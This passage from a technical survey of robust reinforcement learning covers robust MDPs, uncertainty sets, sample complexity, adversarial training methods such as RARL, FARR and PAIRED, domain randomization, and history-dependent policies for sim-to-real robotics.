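The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state by the values of the states that can follow it. Robust value iteration solves the equation as follows:

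1. Start with any guess for the value of every state, such as 0.
2. For each state and action, find the allowed probabilities that give the lowest expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state.
3. Set the state's new value to the highest of these worst-case figures.
4. Repeat until the values hardly change, then choose in each state the action with the highest worst-case figure.

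Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by at most the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 passes reduce the error to less than a hundredth of its initial size. The engineer can also use the size of the changes to decide when to stop. Once no value changes by more than 0.01 in a pass, every value is within 0.1 of the correct answer.

Under the same conditions, Grand-Clément proves that the result does not depend on whether the agent or the adversary commits first. The robust policy is therefore optimal in some world in U that is also the worst world for that policy. In effect, robust planning trains a specialist for a pessimistic world that the calculation itself selects.

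In general, no condition weaker than rectangularity is enough. Grand-Clément proves that the version of the equation with randomized actions gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set, with all its mixtures added, is rectangular by state. A designer who wants to use the equation must either accept independent choices across states or rely on some special feature of the problem.

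With a safety limit, the best policy may need memory even when the set is rectangular. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, study agents that must maximise worst-case reward while keeping a separate safety score above a threshold in the worst case. In their example, the agent first receives either a reward point or a safety point at random, then chooses one more point of either kind. It needs at least one safety point on average. An agent that remembers its first point can always choose the other kind and finish with one of each. If an adversary can set the initial odds anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent, an agent without memory must choose safety 60 per cent of the time in case safety points are scarce. Its guaranteed reward is then 0.8 rather than 1, because the adversary may make reward points scarce instead. Ganguly and Ghosh add the remaining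 safety requirement to the state, so the agent needs to remember one number rather than its whole history.

### A worked backup

A backup is one update of a state's value. For example, suppose a state has two actions, with no immediate rewards or discounting. The risky action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. These nominal probabilities are the designer's best estimates. The safe action is certain to lead to a state worth 8.5.

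An ordinary backup gives the risky action a value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and selects it. If the adversary can move up to 0.1 of probability from one outcome to another, it moves all of it from the good state to the bad one. The probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the risky action's value falls to 8. The robust backup therefore selects the safe action and gives the state a value of 8.5.

The risky action remains better if the adversary can move less than 0.05 of the probability, and the safe action is better if it can move more. Someone has to choose the adversary's limit, so a robust method requires guessing the size of the set instead of the odds.

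With more than two outcomes, the adversary moves probability from the most valuable next state to the least valuable. If the most valuable state's probability reaches zero, the adversary continues with the next most valuable. This can be done by sorting the next states by value, so the backup takes only slightly more computation than an ordinary one.

### An adversary that strikes at every step

A small change in each backup can add up to a large change over a whole task. If a robot must succeed at ten steps in a row, each with a probability of 0.9, it completes the task with a probability of 0.35. If the adversary lowers the probability for every step to 0.8, the probability of completing the task drops to 0.11. Each change is plausible on its own, but the rectangular set also includes the case where every estimate is wrong in the unfavourable direction at once.

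The objection applies especially to simulators. A floor has roughly one coefficient of friction, and it affects every step the robot takes. The worlds an engineer gets by varying friction therefore do not form a rectangular set, because the transition probabilities in one state constrain those in the others. To use the robust Bellman equation, the engineer has to add worlds where friction is low at one moment and high at the next, whenever that is worse for the robot.

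This enlargement can make the guarantee much too pessimistic. Suppose a task has ten steps and only two worlds are possible. In one, each of the first five steps succeeds with probability 0.9 and each of the last five with probability 0.8. In the other, the probabilities are swapped. The robot completes the task with probability 0.19 in either world, but the rectangular version combines the harder half of each and gives 0.11.

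Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, build uncertainty sets from simulators in this way. They take a few settings, such as low, normal and peak customer demand in a warehouse, and let the adversary choose a new mix of the resulting transition probabilities in each state. They suggest similar sets for robot arms with unknown friction and for drones in changing wind. Choosing independently in each state seems reasonable for gusts of wind, which change during a flight, but is harder to justify for the mass of a robot's arm.

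The simplest reply from defenders of robust methods is to restrict the mixtures. Li and colleagues do this by letting the designer rule out some of the adversary's weights. If a mild setting gives each step a success probability of 0.9 and a harsh one gives 0.8, and the harsh setting can have a weight of at most 30 per cent, each step succeeds with a probability of at least 0.87. The guaranteed probability of succeeding at all ten steps rises from 0.11 to 0.25. Choosing the limit does require the designer to make a rough claim about the odds of each setting.

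Another reply is to limit how often the adversary may act. Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed this in 2012 in "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", which lets the system depart from its nominal probabilities only a bounded number of times. If at most one of the ten steps can drop to 0.8, the robot completes the task with a probability of at least 0.31. With three such steps, that minimum falls to 0.24. If the agent can see when a departure has happened, a planner can include the number of departures remaining in the state and use backups as before. The designer must still justify the limit, and a single cause such as a worn motor could affect all ten steps.

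Another proposal has the adversary alter a small number of shared factors, each of which is a distribution over next states. In these uncertainty sets, which Grand-Clément calls r-rectangular, the transition probabilities for each state and action are a mix of the factors with fixed weights. The adversary can alter each factor independently, and altering one changes the transition probabilities together wherever that factor has weight.

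This reply is weaker than it looks. Grand-Clément shows that even with a single factor, the agent may need memory, and evaluating a policy can be NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable if the reward depends only on the current state and action, not on the next state. But then every policy without memory has the same worst-case return as it would if the adversary could choose separately for each state and action. The adversary can do the most harm in every state at once by shifting each factor towards the least valuable next states. The links between states therefore never force it to trade off harm in one state against harm in another, and the guarantee is no higher.

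### Measuring the size of a set

Designers usually define U(s, a) as all distributions within a certain distance, or radius, of the nominal one, and they can measure that distance in several ways. In the table, q₀ is the nominal probabilities and q is the adversary's. The last two columns give the radius the adversary needs to move 0.1 of probability to the bad outcome when there are two outcomes.

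| Measure | Formula | Bad outcome from 10% to 20% | Bad outcome from 1% to 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|q − q₀\| | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L₂ | √Σ (q − q₀)² | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Chi-square | Σ (q − q₀)²/q₀ | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| Kullback–Leibler | Σ q log(q/q₀) | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Total variation is the total probability that the adversary moves. It is half the L₁ distance, one of the L_p distances. An L_p distance is the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of the absolute changes in probability, and L_∞ is the largest single absolute change. None of these measures depends on how likely an outcome was to begin with.

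In an uncertainty set based on chi-square or Kullback–Leibler distance, adding a large amount of probability to a rare event requires a larger radius than adding the same amount to an event that is already fairly common. An event with a nominal probability of zero must stay at zero, because any increase would make the distance infinite. These sets therefore cannot cover an event that the nominal simulator never produces. A total variation set can, if the designer lists the event among the possible next states.

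The choice also affects the arithmetic. For a Kullback–Leibler set of radius δ, the adversary appears to face a search over whole distributions. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use a standard result that reduces it to a search for one number λ. The worst-case value is

max over λ ≥ 0 of {−λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ},

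where V is the value of the next state and E is the average under the nominal probabilities. In the worked backup, a radius of 0.0444 gives the best result at λ ≈ 12.3, and the formula returns 8, the same as moving 0.1 of probability directly.

Value iteration gives approximate answers for all these sets, but exact answers can be much harder to compute. In *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) study when exact answers can be found efficiently. For L₁ and L_∞ sets with a fixed discount factor, they prove that alternately evaluating and improving the policy finds the exact solution in a number of arithmetic operations that is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. For L₂, L₃ and so on, even finding the exact worst case for a fixed policy is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of roots reaches a given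 whole number. Whether this can be decided in polynomial time for square roots has been an open question since 1976. This difficulty does not affect engineers who need only a close approximation.

### What robustness costs in samples

So far the nominal probabilities have been known, but in practice a program often has to estimate them by drawing samples from a simulator. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found that whether guarding against a whole set of worlds takes more samples than planning for one depends on the set.

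In their setting, the program can request a random next state for any state and action in the nominal world. It draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair, uses the observed frequencies as its nominal probabilities and runs robust value iteration. The table below shows how many samples it needs for the policy's worst-case return to be within ε of the best possible, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, σ is the radius, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

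| Problem | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Robust, total variation | SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × the smaller of 1/(1 − γ) and 1/σ |
| Robust, chi-square | At most SA(1 + σ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |

With total variation, the robust problem never needs more samples than the ordinary one. For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it needs about a tenth as many. This is because the adversary makes the states' values more similar. If it can send the agent to the worst state with probability 0.1 at every step, a good position lasts only about ten steps, so the values of any two states differ by at most about 10. In an ordinary MDP with the same discount factor, they can differ by almost 100, and larger differences take more samples to estimate.

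With chi-square sets, by contrast, robust training can need more samples than ordinary training. At a radius of about 1, Shi and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than the formula in the table, which for γ = 0.99 is about 100 times the ordinary requirement. This can happen because the worst case magnifies errors in estimating rare events. If the true chance of a bad outcome is 1 per cent, an adversary with a radius of 1 can raise it to 11 per cent. If the estimate from the samples is 2 per cent, the adversary can raise it to 16 per cent. An error of one percentage point in the estimate therefore becomes an error of five points in the worst case, whereas under total variation it would remain one.

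Kullback–Leibler sets were the least understood of the three until Wang and colleagues derived tighter limits on the number of samples needed in 2026. That number depends on p_min, the smallest nonzero probability in the nominal world. If the radius is smaller than both p_min and (1 − γ)², learning the robust policy takes about as many samples as learning an ordinary one. At a radius of 1, it takes at least about 1/(1 − γ) times as many, provided p_min is small enough.

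When the radius is very large, at least log(1/p_min), the adversary can make any possible next state certain. This threshold is 4.6 if the rarest event has a probability of 1 per cent. The solution then depends only on which next states can occur, not on how often they do. About SA/p_min samples are enough to see them all, and this number doesn't depend on ε. Between these extremes, the upper and lower limits on the number of samples needed can still differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) or more, so nobody yet knows the exact number for many radii that a designer might choose.

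Designers should first decide which errors they expect and choose the set to match, treating the number of samples as secondary, especially when the samples come from a simulator that takes little compute to run. When a set requires few samples, the program can quickly find the best policy for that set's adversary, but that policy may still be far too cautious for the real machine.

These formulas also assume that a computer can list every state, which is impossible when joint angles and velocities vary continuously. Researchers usually approximate the values with a parameterized function, such as a neural network. Li and colleagues point out that standard methods of this kind can diverge in robust problems, even with simple linear functions, unless the uncertainty set is small or the agent discounts the future heavily. They give a method that avoids this restriction for their sets of mixed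 simulator settings. The number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate even without an adversary. Any error in the approximating function remains, however, and the method still requires a finite list of actions, whereas a robot's motor commands usually vary continuously.

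## Learned adversaries and the choice of training worlds

Robust value iteration requires an exact search for the worst world, which is impractical for most robots. Deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, replaces this with a learned search, in which a second network is trained alongside the policy to find conditions that make the policy fail. The second network may miss the worst case, so the policy has no firm guarantee.

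### A second network that pushes

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea in control theory that an error in a model acts like an unexpected force. For example, if the real floor is rougher than the simulated one, an extra push against the robot's feet can stand in for the difference. Engineers can therefore train a policy to withstand well-aimed pushes instead of listing every way the simulator might be wrong.

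The method, known as RARL, trains two networks. The protagonist earns the task's reward, and the adversary earns the negative of that reward. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Give both networks random initial weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and run episodes. At each step both networks observe the state, the protagonist moves the joints and the adversary applies a force. Update the protagonist to raise the total reward.
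3. Hold the protagonist fixed, run more episodes and update the adversary to lower the total reward.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Engineers decide where and how hard the adversary can push. Pinto and colleagues let it push a simulated one-legged hopper on the foot and a cart-pole on the pole. The pushes it learned made physical sense. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go faster to keep the pole up. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

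The maximum force acts like the radius of an uncertainty set. When it is zero, RARL is ordinary training, and as it rises, the protagonist trains on harder episodes. The adversary chooses a new force in every state, so it resembles the adversary in an uncertainty set that is rectangular by state and can be too pessimistic for the same reason.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 without an adversary. In the undisturbed simulator, the best RARL policy for a two-legged walker earned a reward of 5,854, against 5,418 for the best ordinary one. For the hopper and a swimming robot, the best policies from the two methods were about equal. RARL policies also performed better when the team changed the robots' mass or the friction. But the ordinary policies had trained in a single world, so the experiment shows that an adversary is better than no variation and doesn't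 test whether it is better than domain randomization.

### Why the alternation can fail

RARL aims for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither network can do better by changing alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), a recent extension of RARL, notes that an equilibrium must exist if the sets of states and actions are finite. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) attributes the difficulty of finding one to the irregular shape of the objective, and its remedy includes rewarding both networks for keeping their behavior random.

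Alternating updates can fail even when the objective is simple. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, give the example

f(x, y) = y² − x² + αxy,

where the protagonist chooses x to maximise f and the adversary chooses y to minimise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If each fully optimises against the other's last choice, the protagonist sets x = (α/2)y and the adversary sets y = −(α/2)x. With α = 3 and a start at x = 1, the adversary answers with −1.5, the protagonist with −2.25, the adversary with 3.375 and the protagonist with about 5.06. They move further from the equilibrium every round, as they do for any α above 2.

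Small simultaneous steps avoid this. If both players move at the same time, each by 0.1 times its own gradient, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 15 per cent per step. Stopping each phase of RARL early has a similar effect, but Tanabe and colleagues point out that each network still has to learn in an environment that changes whenever the other network does.

In a physical system, the same failure can make a stable machine unstable. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, study linear systems in which the adversary pays a price for the force it uses. In one example, the state at each step is the previous state multiplied by

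2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L,

where K is the controller's setting and L the adversary's. The controller starts at K = −4.6 and the adversary at L = 0, so the multiplier is 0.63 and any disturbance dies away. When the adversary trains against this fixed controller, however, L keeps rising. Above about 2.47 the multiplier exceeds 1, the state grows without limit, and learning cannot continue. The equilibrium, at K = −5.50 and L = 0.88, is perfectly stable, but the alternation never reaches it.

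Zhang and colleagues prove that a different schedule works for these systems. The adversary trains fully against the current controller, the controller takes one small step, and the adversary trains again from scratch. The initial controller must already withstand the worst disturbance, which is a stricter requirement than being stable without disturbances. No such proof covers neural networks controlling a legged robot. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* describes a related practical problem. When a machine is hard to stabilise, learning to knock it over is easier than learning to keep it upright, so the adversary can get too far ahead.

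### A value network that sees the uncertain parameters

Tanabe and colleagues address the instability with an algorithm called M2TD3. It builds on TD3, which trains a value network to predict the return that follows from a state and an action, and adjusts the policy to raise the prediction. In RARL, the value network has no information about the adversary's choice, so its predictions go out of date whenever the adversary changes. M2TD3 gives the value network the uncertain simulator parameters ω, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, as an extra input. The objective is

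maximise over π: min over ω of the average of Q(s, π(s), ω),

where Q is the predicted return and the average runs over stored states s. The policy π doesn't receive ω.

Since Q depends on ω, its gradient gives the direction in which changing ω lowers the policy's expected return fastest, so the algorithm does not need a second policy. Each update moves ω in that direction and moves the policy's weights in the direction that raises Q. The algorithm stores every piece of experience with the ω that produced it, so old data remain useful when the estimate of the worst world changes.

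Following the gradient can lead to a world that is worse than its neighbors but not the worst in the range. M2TD3 therefore keeps several candidate worlds, five by default, and trains the policy against whichever is currently worst. It replaces a candidate with a random one if the candidate comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. Training episodes use parameters from the whole range at first and later concentrate around the candidates.

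In a test with a pendulum of uncertain mass, the average worst-case score was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The standard errors were around 100, so only the difference between one and ten candidates is reasonably clear.

M2TD3 keeps ω fixed for a whole episode, which suits a robot whose mass is unknown but constant. This avoids the exaggerated worlds that result from choosing a new ω in every state. However, engineers must list the parameters that might be wrong, a step RARL was meant to make unnecessary.

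### Worlds where nothing can be done

Both methods share a more basic problem. If the adversary can make the task impossible, it will, and the protagonist then gets the same low reward whatever it does. Suppose one world is solvable, with a best possible score of 10, and another is hopeless. Two policies score as follows:

| Policy | Solvable world | Hopeless world | Worst case | Largest regret |
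|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clumsy | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The two policies tie under the worst-case criterion because both score 0 in the hopeless world. No policy can do better there, so neither has any regret in that world, and the skilled policy's regret is lower by 6 overall. The skilled policy also has the higher average score, by 5 to 2 if the worlds are equally likely, though its lead falls to 0.6 if nine worlds in ten are hopeless.

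Training in unsolvable worlds can also teach an agent the wrong behavior. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world with a small platform surrounded by lava. The agent loses 1 point per step until it finds a hidden goal, and stepping into lava ends the episode with a 15-point penalty, even if the goal is there. The adversary learned to always put the goal in lava, and the protagonist learned to jump straight in, since searching only added to its losses. Domain randomization produced the same behavior because most possible goal positions were in lava.

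The obvious remedy is to limit the adversary's strength by hand. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) found that a zero-sum adversary almost always does best by pushing as hard as it can. They added a cooperative term to its reward so that it adjusts its force to a level from which the protagonist can recover and learn. A single force limit is easy enough to tune, but a warehouse simulator may have thousands of possible layouts, and Lanier and colleagues doubt that anyone could write rules to exclude every unreachable shelf and permanently blocked corridor.

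### Restricting the adversary to feasible worlds

Their alternative, Feasible Adversarial Robust RL (FARR), defines a world as feasible if some policy can achieve a return of at least λ in it. The engineer chooses λ, for example as the lowest return that a well-adapted robot should be able to achieve anywhere it might be used. FARR keeps the ordinary worst-case game, in which the adversary can choose any world, but adds a large penalty for the adversary if it chooses an infeasible one.

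Lanier and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must decide whether to try to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets, without knowing which. The left cabinet is easy to reach, the middle one is harder, and the right one is locked. A failed attempt costs points, so in the ordinary game, where the adversary can choose the locked cabinet, the robot never tries. With λ = 1 and a penalty of 500 for the locked cabinet, the adversary chooses the middle one and the robot always tries.

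Nobody knows in advance which worlds are feasible, so FARR has to find out by training:

1. Keep a growing collection of protagonist policies and another of worlds.
2. For each world, train a separate policy on that world alone. If it earns less than λ, treat the world as infeasible.
3. Score every protagonist policy in every world, apply the penalties, and compute the equilibrium of the resulting table of scores. This gives a probability for each policy and each world.
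4. Train a new protagonist policy against that mix of worlds, add a few random worlds, and repeat.

In the lava world, FARR achieved the best worst-case return over the feasible goals. Lanier and colleagues also tested three simulated robots under random sideways forces, with three values of λ for each. Ordinary worst-case training failed consistently because the adversary chose forces that no policy could withstand. FARR did well in every setting, while domain randomization and regret-based training did well only in some.

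FARR has to train an extra policy for every world. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this takes a lot of computation when a policy needs many interactions with the environment to learn the task. If training fails in a difficult but solvable world, FARR wrongly treats that world as infeasible, and the protagonist loses the practice it most needs. FARR also finds new worlds by random search, which becomes less effective as the number of parameters grows.

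### Rewarding the adversary for regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, change the adversary's reward instead of restricting its choices. Their method, PAIRED, trains three agents. An adversary designs a world, and a protagonist and an antagonist each attempt the task in it several times. The adversary and the antagonist both earn the estimated regret, and the protagonist loses it:

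estimated regret = antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return.

In a world that neither agent can solve, both score the same and the adversary gets no reward. It is rewarded only for worlds that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If the task also rewards speed, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest such world, because the antagonist finishes it fastest. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to design harder worlds, which produces a curriculum without anyone planning it.

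When success and failure are clearly distinct, minimising the largest regret selects a policy that succeeds in every solvable world, provided such a policy exists. Suppose every success scores between 8 and 10 and every failure between 0 and 1. A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible has a regret of at most 2 in any world, while one that fails in a solvable world has a regret of at least 7 there. Dennis and colleagues prove the general result and show that optimising the average or worst-case score does not guarantee such a policy. They also prove that PAIRED's protagonist minimises the largest regret at equilibrium if the adversary and antagonist together play the best response to it, but they do not prove that training reaches an equilibrium.

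In the main experiment, the adversary built grid mazes by placing walls, a goal and a starting point. The team tested the protagonists on mazes designed by people, with 50 trials per method on each maze. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's policies succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, those from ordinary worst-case training in 10 per cent, and those from domain randomization in none. On a second difficult maze, PAIRED's policies succeeded in 18 per cent of trials and the others in none. Randomly placed blocks seldom form corridors, so policies trained with domain randomization got little practice at following them.

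In a second experiment, an adversary could twist the joints of the simulated hopper. Dennis and colleagues raised the limit on the adversary's strength over 300 rounds until it equaled the hopper's, then removed the limit. The ordinary adversary drove the reward to zero for the rest of training, but PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable.

FARR and PAIRED both discount hopeless worlds, but they can select different policies. As in the two-world example, FARR's worst-case criterion emphasizes worlds where even the best policy earns little, while PAIRED's regret criterion emphasizes worlds where a policy can fall further short of the best achievable return. Lanier and colleagues therefore see regret as suited to training a broadly capable agent, and worst-case return over feasible worlds as suited to an engineer who needs a minimum standard everywhere.

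### How well regret can be estimated

True regret depends on the best possible policy for each world, which is unknown, so PAIRED's estimate can be too low or too high. If both the protagonist and the antagonist fail in a solvable world, the estimate is zero and the adversary gets no reward for proposing that world. If success has a probability of one half whatever the agent does, true regret is zero. But with four attempts each, the antagonist's best score averages 0.94 and the protagonist's mean score averages 0.5, so the adversary gets an average reward of 0.44 for a world in which the agents can learn nothing.

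Later methods drop the antagonist. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes small random changes to worlds with high estimated regret and keeps the changed worlds that also have high estimated regret. Such methods usually estimate regret with either positive value loss, which measures how far returns exceed the value network's predictions, or maximum Monte Carlo, which subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the agent has achieved in that world.

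In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested these estimates in a simulator where a robot drives to a goal using laser range readings. They compared the scores of 2,500 layouts with the robot's success rate in each. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate and did not correlate with how much the robot could still learn from a layout. Positive value loss did little better. Much of the training therefore went to layouts the robot had already mastered. Training on regret worked well in simpler settings where the team could compute it exactly, so the problem was the estimates rather than the principle of training on regret.

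Their replacement scores a world by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate there. This "learnability" is 0.25 for a world the policy solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90 per cent of the time, and zero for worlds it always or never solves. By default, the algorithm tries the policy in 5,000 random worlds, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and draws half of each training batch from them for the next 50 updates.

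To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues ran each policy in 10,000 random but solvable worlds, found the ones where it did worst, and ran it there again so that bad luck in the first run would not affect the result. Their method beat domain randomization and the regret-based methods across four sets of tasks. But it applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure, and it gives no priority to a solvable world that the policy has never solved. Unlike true regret, it has no worst-case guarantee.

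Estimating regret accurately remains an open problem. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge, partly because bad luck in a random world can look like room for improvement. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) seeks better estimates, while *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects worlds by learnability instead.

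### Choosing informative worlds without a full adversary

Engineers can also keep the randomization range fixed and choose more carefully which environments within it to train on. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, began with a simulated spacecraft that has to land softly with an engine of unknown strength. Engine strength ranged from 8 to 20, and weaker engines made landing harder. Policies trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than policies trained on all of it, presumably because a policy that can land with a weak engine can also land with a strong one.

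Usually nobody knows which worlds are hard. Active domain randomization finds them by running the current policy in a reference world and in a randomized one, and training a network called a discriminator to identify which run came from which world. A set of small sampling networks receives more reward for proposing worlds where the discriminator can easily identify the runs, and a repulsion term keeps their proposals varied. As the policy learns to handle a world, its behavior there comes to resemble its behavior in the reference world, and the samplers shift to other worlds. In the landing task, they sampled almost evenly for 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines, and later on weak ones.

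Mehta and colleagues also tested two tasks on real robot arms, with 125 trials per method in each setting. Their policies matched or outperformed those trained with uniform randomization, and their results varied less. However, worlds that produce unfamiliar behavior are not always useful for training. In an initial version of the landing experiment, engine strengths went as low as 6, where landing is almost impossible. The samplers concentrated on these worlds and the policies degenerated, so the team narrowed the range. The team regards such lopsided sampling as a useful warning that a range is wrong, though an engineer has to notice it.

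Finding hard worlds by running the policy in many candidates and selecting the worst few takes a great deal of simulation. *Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this with PDTS, a method that trains a small model to predict from a world's parameters how badly the current policy will do there. For each batch, PDTS draws 64 times as many candidate worlds as it needs and scores them all with the model, without simulating any. The scores come from a random draw among the predictions that fit the data so far, so PDTS sometimes selects worlds whose predictions are uncertain.

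PDTS then selects a batch of parameters that have high predicted risk and are far apart from each other. A method that selects only by highest score will fill the batch with near-copies of one world if it has enough candidates. An earlier method that ignored distance collapsed on a walking task with only eight times as many candidates as it needed.

In simulation, PDTS reached uniform randomization's best average return with 2.4 times fewer training steps on a task where an arm pushes a puck, and 1.3 times fewer on the landing task, but it did not speed up every task. In the worst tenth of test worlds, its return was at least 8 per cent higher than uniform randomization's on all three robotics tasks, and 73 per cent higher for landing. Qu and colleagues varied the engine strength from 4 to 20, although Mehta and colleagues had found landing impossible below about 7.5. If the two simulators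 behave alike, much of that 73 per cent may come from gentler crashes rather than more landings. PDTS does not estimate what the best policy could achieve, so it cannot distinguish a world where the task is impossible from one the policy has not yet mastered.

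## Policies that identify their world while acting

A policy that reacts only to the current state must respond to that state the same way in every training world, however carefully engineers choose the worlds. If one world requires a light grip and another a firm one, the policy must compromise, even long after the robot's movements have shown which world it is in. Supporters of adaptive policies consider this wasteful, because a few moments of experience often reveal how slippery a floor is or how heavy a load is, and a policy with memory can then act almost as if it had been trained for that world alone.

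Sometimes no good compromise exists. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example where a controller must keep a number x near zero. At each step,

next x = ax + u,

where u is the controller's push and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without a push, x grows by 10 per cent per step in both worlds, but it keeps its sign in one and flips it in the other. A controller that sets u = kx multiplies x by a + k, which must lie between −1 and 1. That requires a negative k in one world and a positive k in the other.

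A controller that stores the previous value can set u = −0.21 × (previous x), which works in both worlds. Starting from 1, the size of x goes to 1.1, 1, 0.87 and 0.75, and keeps shrinking. The previous value has the same sign as the current one if a is positive and the opposite sign if a is negative, so the push counteracts the growth in both worlds without the controller ever calculating a.

### A world drawn but never announced

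Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, describe domain randomization as a latent MDP, which is a set of MDPs with the same states and actions, each with a probability. The simulator draws one MDP at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. The agent observes the states but is not told which MDP it is in, so the best policy generally depends on the whole history of states and actions.

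The history matters because it changes the odds. After each step, an ideal agent would update the weight of every candidate world m by

new weight = old weight × P_m(s′ | s, a),

and rescale the weights to add up to 1. Suppose a foot is three times as likely to slip on ice as on asphalt, and the two surfaces are equally likely at first. After one slip the odds favor ice by 3 to 1, after two by 9 to 1, and after five by 243 to 1. The current state and these weights contain everything in the history that matters for choosing an action.

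A policy can learn to identify its world without being rewarded specifically for doing so. Training maximizes the average return, and a network with memory can raise that average by adapting its behavior to each world, which it can distinguish only from its history. Training therefore favors storing any information that improves later actions, which explains how OpenAI's Rubik's Cube policy came to store information about the cube's size. Training can also favor deliberately testing the world, if the expected benefit later in the episode exceeds the reward lost by testing.

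### What it costs not to know

Chen and colleagues calculate how much return a policy can lose because it isn't told which world it is in. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return over M equally likely worlds, and that the real world is one of them. Each episode lasts H steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The table gives bounds on the policy's regret in the real world, omitting constant factors.

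| Training worlds | Limit on regret |
|---|---|
| M distinguishable worlds | At most D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| Any M worlds | At most D √(M³H log(MH)) |
| The hardest sets of M worlds, for any policy | At least √(DMH) |

Here S is the number of states. Worlds are distinguishable if, for every pair of them, some action in some state leads to next-state probabilities that differ by at least δ in L₁ distance. In every world, for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in at most D steps on average.

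For distinguishable worlds, regret depends on the episode length H only through logarithms, so a much longer episode adds little regret. The slip example suggests that this is because evidence from separate observations multiplies, so cutting the chance of a wrong identification from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only about twice as many observations. Once the agent has identified its world, it can act as the specialist would for the rest of the episode.

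The agent might never tell apart worlds that are almost identical. Suppose it loses Δ reward per step by acting on the wrong world, and needs about 1/Δ² steps to notice the difference. It soon notices a large Δ, and a tiny Δ does little harm even over the whole episode. The loss is greatest when Δ is about 1/√H, where H is the number of steps in the episode, and it then totals about √H. That is 100 out of a possible 10,000, or 1 per cent, in an episode of 10,000 steps, and only 0.1 per cent in an episode of a million steps. A policy without memory may keep losing the same share of the reward however long the episode is. In the two-world example, the policy that flips a coin at every visit keeps losing half the available reward.

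The lower limit shows that no training method can remove the square root of H in general. The upper limits are less useful as predictions for a particular robot. With 10 worlds and δ = 0.1, M³/δ⁴ is 10 million. A robot that acts 50 times a second would need about 56 hours to take that many steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the upper limits may grow faster with M and 1/δ than necessary.

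Friction and mass vary continuously, which gives infinitely many worlds. For this case, Chen and colleagues prove a limit of about

D √(dH log(HN)) / p + Lε,

where d and N measure how complicated the set of worlds is, p is the probability of drawing a world within distance ε of the real one, and L measures how quickly the policy's return changes with that distance. If only 1 per cent of draws come that close to reality, the first term is 100 times what it would be if all of them did. Widening the randomization range can therefore weaken the guarantee even for a policy with perfect memory.

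### Why the average-optimal policy can't do much worse

The proof doesn't require knowing what the trained policy does. Chen and colleagues compare it with a simpler policy that explores first and then uses what it has found:

1. Construct the simpler policy and show that its regret is at most C in every world.
2. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average regret is also at most C.
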